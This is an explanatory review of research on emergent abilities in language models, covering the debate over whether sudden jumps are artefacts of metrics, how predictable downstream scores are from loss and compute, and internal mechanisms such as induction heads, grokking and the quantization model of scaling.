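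In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to hurdling. An athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. He argues that many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, are like the hurdle because every step has to succeed. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes correctly 12 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so 82 per cent of the time. For the user, this is a real change from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, even though accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

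### Rescoring the arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 by asking it to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. They used the four versions then available through OpenAI's interface, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. Performance on this measure improved smoothly with scale.

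They also generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula p^k implies. This undermines the claim that the small models lacked the ability, which was present but too weak for the original tests to detect.

The smoothness of the curves is less certain. Each curve has only four points, with a 26-fold difference in parameters between the last two. Berti and colleagues point out irregularities in several. They also object that the graph of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look modest.

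Their other objection is that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong digit. This flaw matters for judging how good a model is at arithmetic, but it matters less for the argument about emergence, which only requires a quantity that changes smoothly and accounts for the jump in the exact-match score.

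Some tasks can't sensibly be scored with partial credit. For example, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only reasonable measure for unscrambling the letters of a word. Researchers can still measure the probability the model assigned to the right word, so the metric argument could apply even to this task. But they can't do this when a task has no single right answer. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which researchers, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. It would be hard to find a simple, continuous measure that predicted when a future model would start to improve such plans significantly.

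### Jumps in BIG-bench and in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined which metrics the reported jumps in BIG-bench depended on. They used an emergence score taken from the BIG-bench paper, in which y₁, y₂ and so on are the results of successively larger models:

score = ±(highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The emergence score divides a curve's range by its median step, so a curve scores highly if it covers a wide range mostly in small steps. The score is positive if the best result came from a larger model than the worst one. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics had any results that looked emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, the cut-off was a score of 100, which they consider too strict. Results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, for example, have a range of 85 and a median step of 10, so they score only 8.5.

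Schaeffer and colleagues also used Wei's hand-labelled examples, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on that cut-off. In these examples, the jumps occurred under only four metrics, and exact string match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The 92 per cent figure is weak evidence by itself. If most BIG-bench tasks used these two metrics, most of the jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Comparing two metrics on the same task is more informative, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because its outputs were public. They replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. Suppose a question has two options and successive models give the right one probabilities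 of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, while the squared error falls from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps disappeared on the tasks they tested, but Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2022. They measured LaMDA's loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even among models whose scores were no better than chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, they found that the average loss improved for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.01 on another has an average loss of 2.31. A model that gives it 0.5 on both has a loss of only 0.69, even though it favors neither answer. LaMDA's losses on right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy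 rose. Part of the smooth improvement in loss was therefore unrelated to the ability the tests were meant to measure.

They also rescored three tasks with the partial-credit metrics that BIG-bench provides, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare sequences of words with a reference answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that small changes in the error rate per token can move both sharply. Wei has a better counterexample in a task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. On that task, the loss itself has a large kink in its trend, which the argument about metrics does not explain.

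For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when a correct result required getting several images right in a row. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create an apparent jump, but not that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model.

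### What the argument refuted and what it left open

The evidence supports the warning that a jump in a score does not prove a sudden change in the model. The choice of metric probably explains most of the apparent jump in arithmetic. Wei and Tay (2022) wrote in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that no model improved smoothly on arithmetic, exam questions or word meanings, but the underlying improvement in arithmetic, at least, was much more gradual than the scores suggested.

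The Stanford paper claims only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may have such abilities. Public accounts went further than the evidence. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 findings.

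The paper also did not show that anyone could forecast a jump. Wei wrote in his reply that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results is a partial exception, since it extrapolated the negative logarithm of the pass rate, much as in the addition example. But small models sometimes pass the tests that come with programming problems. Barak objects that, for many complex tasks, researchers do not know which simpler components to measure until a model has solved the task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" because the paper does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

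Some of the 2022 examples are reversals, in which a technique that hurts small models helps large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting did not beat direct answers on maths word problems until LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters, and Wei notes that it makes small models worse. Rescaling the graph cannot remove such a reversal, because any measure that rises with the share of correct answers would show it. Gradual improvement could still be the cause. Suppose a model gets a four-step problem right 10 per cent of the time when it answers directly. Writing out the steps would lower this to 6 per cent if each step had a 50 per cent chance of being right, and raise it to 66 per cent if each had a 90 per cent chance. The reversal matters to anyone choosing how to use the model, but it doesn't require a new mechanism.

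Later experiments have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports one on MMLU under the Brier score, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports others in the probability of the correct token. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some jumps to chance, because training runs that differ only in their random starting points can end up good or bad at a task, and the odds of success rise gradually with scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all.

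The emergent abilities of 2022 are therefore weak evidence of a paradigm shift. They appeared in models that developers had built and trained in much the same way as the smaller ones, so they do not indicate a new method. Whether any of them involved a new internal algorithm cannot be determined from test scores, since even a gradual improvement in addition could come from a network that switched, one type of sum at a time, from memorised answers to a general procedure.

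## What stayed unpredictable after the metrics were changed

Partial credit and larger tests turn some apparent jumps into gradual improvement, but they have not made test scores predictable in general. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported tasks on which models got worse as they grew, tasks with no clear trend, and abilities that stayed at chance level and then improved sharply, even when measured with smooth metrics.

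Much of the argument over these results treats three separate claims as one. The first is that ability is a function of loss, so two models with the same loss get the same test scores. The second is that this function is smooth, with no threshold at which scores suddenly start to rise. The third and strongest is that people know the function in advance and can predict the score of a model with a lower loss than any existing one. Suppose every model with a loss above 2.2 scores 25 per cent on a four-option test, and below 2.2 scores rise steadily as the loss falls. Ability is then a function of loss, but the function has a kink, and someone who has seen only models above 2.2 can't tell whether the kink exists or where it is.

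### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to a 2024 study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. These included BoolQ (yes/no questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a description) and tasks from BIG-bench. In the best case, a model's score y depends on its loss x on held-out text as follows:

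y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. A plot of the score against exp(c · x) is then a straight line, which is easy to extend to better models. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to a line of this kind, and 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, met the standard. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

| Type | What happens to scores as loss falls |
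|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | They tend to improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | They show no visible relationship to loss |
| Breakthrough | They stay flat, climb steeply and level off |

Inverse scaling can produce the worst forecasts, because performance that falls as models grow sometimes starts to rise again, a pattern researchers call U-shaped. GPT-4, for example, reversed the downward trend on hindsight neglect, and measuring the earlier decline more finely would have given no reason to expect this.

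Gadre and colleagues found performance on single tasks hard to predict, but got clearer trends by averaging over dozens of tests. Such an average is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor measure of any one ability. A dangerous ability could easily be missing from the average or make up a tiny part of it.

The type of curve also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre's study and a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, using 200 saved versions of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten tasks gave clearly different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The studies differed in how many answer options they gave the models, among other things. BoolQ seemed to have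 no trend in Magnusson's results only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's.

Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular in a better experiment, and some of the 18 regular ones might not stay regular. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on two existing projects that may share unknown biases. They also say that their finding concerns current practice, which better methods of measuring and fitting might improve. The 39 per cent figure covers one list of tasks under one set-up, so it doesn't estimate the share of all abilities that people can predict. It still shows that assuming a simple curve without checking is risky.

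### Wrong answers can spoil a forecast

A year after making the metric argument, the three Stanford researchers and new colleagues followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to find where it loses its connection with compute (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

A language model gives each answer option some probability of coming next. The options compete with every other possible continuation, so their probabilities usually add up to much less than 1. The scoring program discards all other continuations and divides each option's probability by the total for the listed options. It then takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer. In the following invented example, a larger model predicts the right answer better and still loses the mark:

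| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns more probability to the right answer, but the probability it assigns to a tempting wrong answer has risen even more. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probability of each wrong option, which a scaling law for the loss on the right answer doesn't do.

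Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only 40 per cent did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little difference, and converting them to right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlations further. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, but a smooth metric is evidently not always predictable.

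These correlations are for single questions, and the average over a whole test can be steadier because some of the fluctuations cancel out. Such fluctuations aren't evidence of a new kind of system, since both models in the example could have learned in exactly the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues also think it may be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers.

### When equal loss means equal ability

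*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides some of the best evidence that ability is a function of loss. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All three used the same tokenizer, the same mix of English and Chinese text, and nearly the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA. The team saved a version of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested these versions on 12 tasks.

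Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curves for all three model sizes. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well if they had reached the same loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained from scratch on different amounts of text, showed the same pattern.

Keeping the training data fixed matters a great deal. Lourie and colleagues compared models that Gadre's team had trained on two collections of web text and other material, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on held-out text from C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training collection seemed better.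 A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so models trained on it predict code better without necessarily being better at English.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares two generations of an open model, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differ only in their training text. At the same loss on held-out C4 text, V2 models start to beat chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA earlier than V1 models. Developers often change their data from one model to the next, so a curve fitted to last year's models may not apply to this year's, even if the relationship between loss and accuracy is exact within each generation.

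*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls the relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence. It credits the broadest evidence to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with equal perplexity had equal capabilities even when they differed in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. In a narrower check, Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Both versions followed the same trend on several easy tests. The models had at most 134 million parameters, so this result alone is weak evidence about frontier systems.

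The correspondence between loss and abilities can hold even for abilities that nobody can predict. Lourie and colleagues therefore conclude that a researcher who finds a way to reach a given loss with less compute, on the same data, also needs less compute to get whatever abilities come with that loss, and doesn't need to know what they are. This helps with improving a model, but not much with deciding beforehand whether it will be safe to release.

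### Thresholds that survive a smooth metric

Du's results also count against the claim that the function is smooth. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the 12 tasks. On the other four, which were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (maths word problems), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

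Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained, which suggests that right-or-wrong marking did not cause the flat stretch. At losses above 2.2, the Brier score improved but never fell below 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. As with LaMDA's losses, the score can improve because a model becomes less confident, without getting more answers right. Snell and colleagues also found that improvement started suddenly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a probability-based metric.

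A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, scores start to rise when the number of parameters reaches

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where η is the loss at the threshold, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are constants from the scaling law. The formula is sensitive to small errors. Taking the exponent of 0.34 from the Chinchilla law, suppose someone believes that the threshold is 0.5 above the floor when it is really 0.4 above it. The necessary size is then 1.9 times what they expect.

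The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not have further thresholds. At 2.2, the same models began to score above chance with no change in their training data or method, which is the most relevant detail for the question of a paradigm shift.

Chance can also create a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between.

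If the share of successful runs at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the most common outcome changes from failure to success between the second and third sizes, even though the share rises steadily. Someone who trains only one model at each size could see a jump at any point, or a success followed by a failure at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The typical result jumped, while the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually. There was one real threshold: no run succeeded until the network had at least three layers or, with depth fixed, at least two attention heads per layer. But most runs started to succeed only at larger sizes, so anyone plotting single runs would have overestimated the minimum size.

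The two groups remained under a continuous metric based on the highest loss on any token in the answer. Zhao and colleagues also found them in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer in each, and trained them on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored near zero, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The first group had not learned to give answers in the required format, so the split reflects differences in format more than in knowledge. When the experiment used the model with 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies learned the format.

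Changes in the odds that a run succeeds can even produce inverse or U-shaped scaling. On a counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell over some ranges of model size, but the average among successful runs kept rising. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* adds evidence from ordinary pretraining, with ten random starts for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, even though training was smooth overall.

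These results show that equal loss does not always mean equal ability. In Zhao's experiments, one-layer networks perfectly solved sums of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones, so good prediction of familiar data did not guarantee the wider skill. Equal loss may be a good sign of equal ability on broad tests, but a weaker one for a particular skill that some runs learn and others don't. Frontier companies can't easily check this, because repeating their largest runs with dozens of seeds would cost far too much.

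### How far ahead forecasts work

Forecasting a score from loss also requires forecasting the loss, which is harder than the neat published curves suggest. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that researchers saw no scaling law in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but got an accurate law when they tried 256. That law extrapolated well to models about ten times larger. Forecasts for models much larger than that depend mostly on the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off, and estimates of the floor varied widely between separate samples of runs.

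Even with a perfect loss forecast, it would be hard to predict the steep part of a score curve from its flat start. For example, scores on two tests might rise from 25 to 90 per cent along S-shaped curves that are identical except that one is steepest at a loss of 2.0 and the other at 1.8. At a loss of 2.4, a model might score 26.2 per cent on the first test and 25.2 per cent on the second, a difference that could easily be missed with 1,000 questions per test. At a loss of 1.8, the scores would be 82.3 and 57.5 per cent.

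Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information out of the flat part. They fine-tuned weak models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that scores then started to rise at a higher loss. More examples moved the threshold further. They described performance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at the threshold, B is the score before the threshold, and A is the slope after it. E is modelled as E = k · (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted to the data. Extending this curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of E for models without fine-tuning.

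They fitted the formula to versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or close to chance, and checked it against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the forecast would have worked. It needed as little as 23% of the compute required to reach the threshold on MMLU and 26% on GSM8K, but about half on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

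For a company that multiplies its training compute by four each year, this gives at most a year's warning. A margin of 0.1 in the loss is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 per cent. They predicted that a larger version trained on the same data would start to improve at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss could put the size off by a factor of two or three. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because it concerns a model that Meta did not release.

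The method also needs examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability nobody has thought to test. Because larger models already had all four abilities in the main experiment, the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold extrapolation with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation of GPT-4's programming scores. OpenAI could extrapolate further because its small models already solved some of the problems.

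Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, are more optimistic. They replaced the usual formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 open training runs. The network takes a model's test scores from the first 20 per cent of a run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss. The network also worked on a model that is only partly a transformer, and on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in its training data had 1 billion.

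Hu and colleagues conclude that existing laws fail because their formulas are too rigid, not because downstream scores are inherently unpredictable. Their results support this for predicting the rest of a run already under way. But the network needs data from the start of the run, so it can't predict what a model will be able to do before training begins. The errors are also small partly because some scores hardly change. Always guessing the average MMLU score from the training data would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. On BoolQ, the same guess would have given an error of 7.0, compared with 5.3.

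About nine-tenths of the improvement came from the flexible model and the record of past scores. The rest came from using losses on individual tokens. Two models with the same average loss can have different losses on individual tokens, and some of that difference is evidently related to what the models can do.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the scores that the best developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 released models and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98 per cent of models fall below at each level of compute. Models pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP could reach about 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH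 benchmark.

Among base models, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. The upper limit on scores for models with further training was much more regular. On four tests it was also stable over time, as close to 98 per cent of the models released in the following three months scored below it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so it doesn't show that the curves can predict the scores of models larger than any yet trained.

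Maths was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Leaked test questions could explain some of the gains in maths. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of leakage in a related test, the 2025 AIME competition, and found no clear evidence, but could not rule out a modest effect.

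Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe or architecture would produce this pattern, with later models scoring above the limit at the same pretraining compute. Better data could have the same effect, so the pattern does not identify the cause. It is still a more specific sign of a changed recipe than an unforeseen jump, which can occur when the recipe stays the same.

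## Sudden changes inside small networks

In a few small networks, researchers understand the internal algorithm behind a sudden improvement well enough to watch it form. The best-known cases are induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, and grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. Both appear during the training of a single network, whereas most of the jumps reported in 2022 came from comparing finished models of different sizes. A sudden change during training does not necessarily produce a jump between model sizes.

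### Induction heads

An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads in different layers that together repeat patterns. Suppose a story mentions the Dursley family, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "ley". The first head copies information about each token to the token after it, so "ley" carries a record that it followed "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses that record to find the earlier "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" next.

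The procedure also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it is a simple algorithm rather than a memorised list of phrases. In a standard transformer it needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first one's output.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training and measured their in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a passage. They calculated this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period.

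The change left a visible bump in the training loss, where the curve briefly became steeper instead of continuing to flatten. Learning arithmetic would hardly show up on the same curve, because it affects so few tokens. The change also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, for example, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and after the change the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" instead of "Potter".

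There is strong evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could look up a token by the one before it, which makes induction possible with a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The team also removed individual heads from trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

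They did no such removal experiments on their large models and relied mainly on timing, with as few as 15 snapshots per training run. Some other change, such as layers learning to use each other's output, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find induction heads that performed more abstract matching, including one that linked corresponding words in English, French and German. These selected examples make it plausible that induction heads play a wider role, but don't show how much of in-context learning they explain.

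### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained on half of all the division problems with a modulus of 97. The transformer got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

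In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network like this learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. It soon memorised the training examples, and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The network converts each number into angles and adds numbers by adding their angles. Leaving out the weight on each term, the score it gives to a possible answer c for the sum of a and b is approximately

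score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5. An answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 from the wave with k = 14, almost as much as the right answer. But it gets −0.99 from the wave with k = 35, and its total is only 1.4. Removing any of the five waves from the network's output made its loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

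Researchers call a quantity a progress measure if it changes fairly smoothly before a sudden improvement and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues defined two. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five waves, to measure how well the general algorithm works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed the five waves and measured performance on the training examples, to see how much the network still depended on memorisation.

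| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general algorithm was therefore in place well before the test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training. The general algorithm needs smaller parameters than memorisation, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power's division network did, so weight decay cannot be the only possible cause.

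All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this jump, because the test loss is a continuous measure and it also drops suddenly. Yet the underlying change was gradual, even though the network ended up with a different algorithm from the one it started with. A measure can therefore change smoothly while a network changes how it solves a problem.

These progress measures would not have given an early warning. Nanda and colleagues identified the five waves by examining the finished network, and they could not predict when the test loss would drop. Different training settings can also lead networks to learn different circuits for the same task, according to earlier experiments cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

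The long delay also depends on training conditions. Power and colleagues found that with more training data, performance on new problems lagged less behind performance on the training examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

Sudden improvement can also occur without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks saw each example only once and initially did poorly on both training and test problems. They gradually built up useful internal features before suddenly mastering the task. On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak describes a similar result for parity problems, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. The error fell abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing more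 gradually.

### How sudden steps can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that much of what networks learn consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of examples that need the k-th skill is

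pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. Suppose each example needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the example from b to a. After a network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a) · Σ pₖ, summed over all k > n

The sum is the share of examples that require a skill the network hasn't learned. For large n it is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the reducible loss, Lₙ − a, follows a power law in the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, and the reducible loss follows the same power law in model size.

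The steps become invisible because each one affects so few examples. With α = 1, for example, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Share of the remainder that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.10% |

The loss on examples that need skill number 1,001 falls all at once from b to a, while the total reducible loss falls by a thousandth. The steps in the total loss are even smaller with an exponent closer to those of real language models.

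Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity problems whose frequencies in the data followed a power law. Small networks learned individual problems abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss across problems followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have this structure.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from the Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the scaling exponent for parameters was 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, but the largest model did not fit the curve. The loss dropped at one particular model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. This could mean that many skills contribute to each prediction, or that there are no discrete skills. With only one training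 run per size, some of the sharp drops could be due to random variation.

They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups by which parameters the smallest model seemed to use to predict them. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On logarithmic axes, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many others. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

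Later work has mostly modified the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) says that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent, and that the groups researchers recover often do not match skills that people can interpret.

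Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added prerequisites. In their version, a network tends to learn a skill earlier if more examples need it and if the skills it already has make the new one easier. For instance, computing x⁸ is easier for a network that can already square numbers. On 64 parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a single task typically did. They also applied the theory to a transformer that writes numerals as English words, but not to a large language model.

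Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This is harder when abilities have prerequisites, because frequency alone no longer determines the order of learning.

### New algorithms under an old recipe

A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't changing qualitatively inside. Even a large internal change may leave only a small bump in the curve, as the formation of induction heads does, and learning a rare skill may leave no visible trace.

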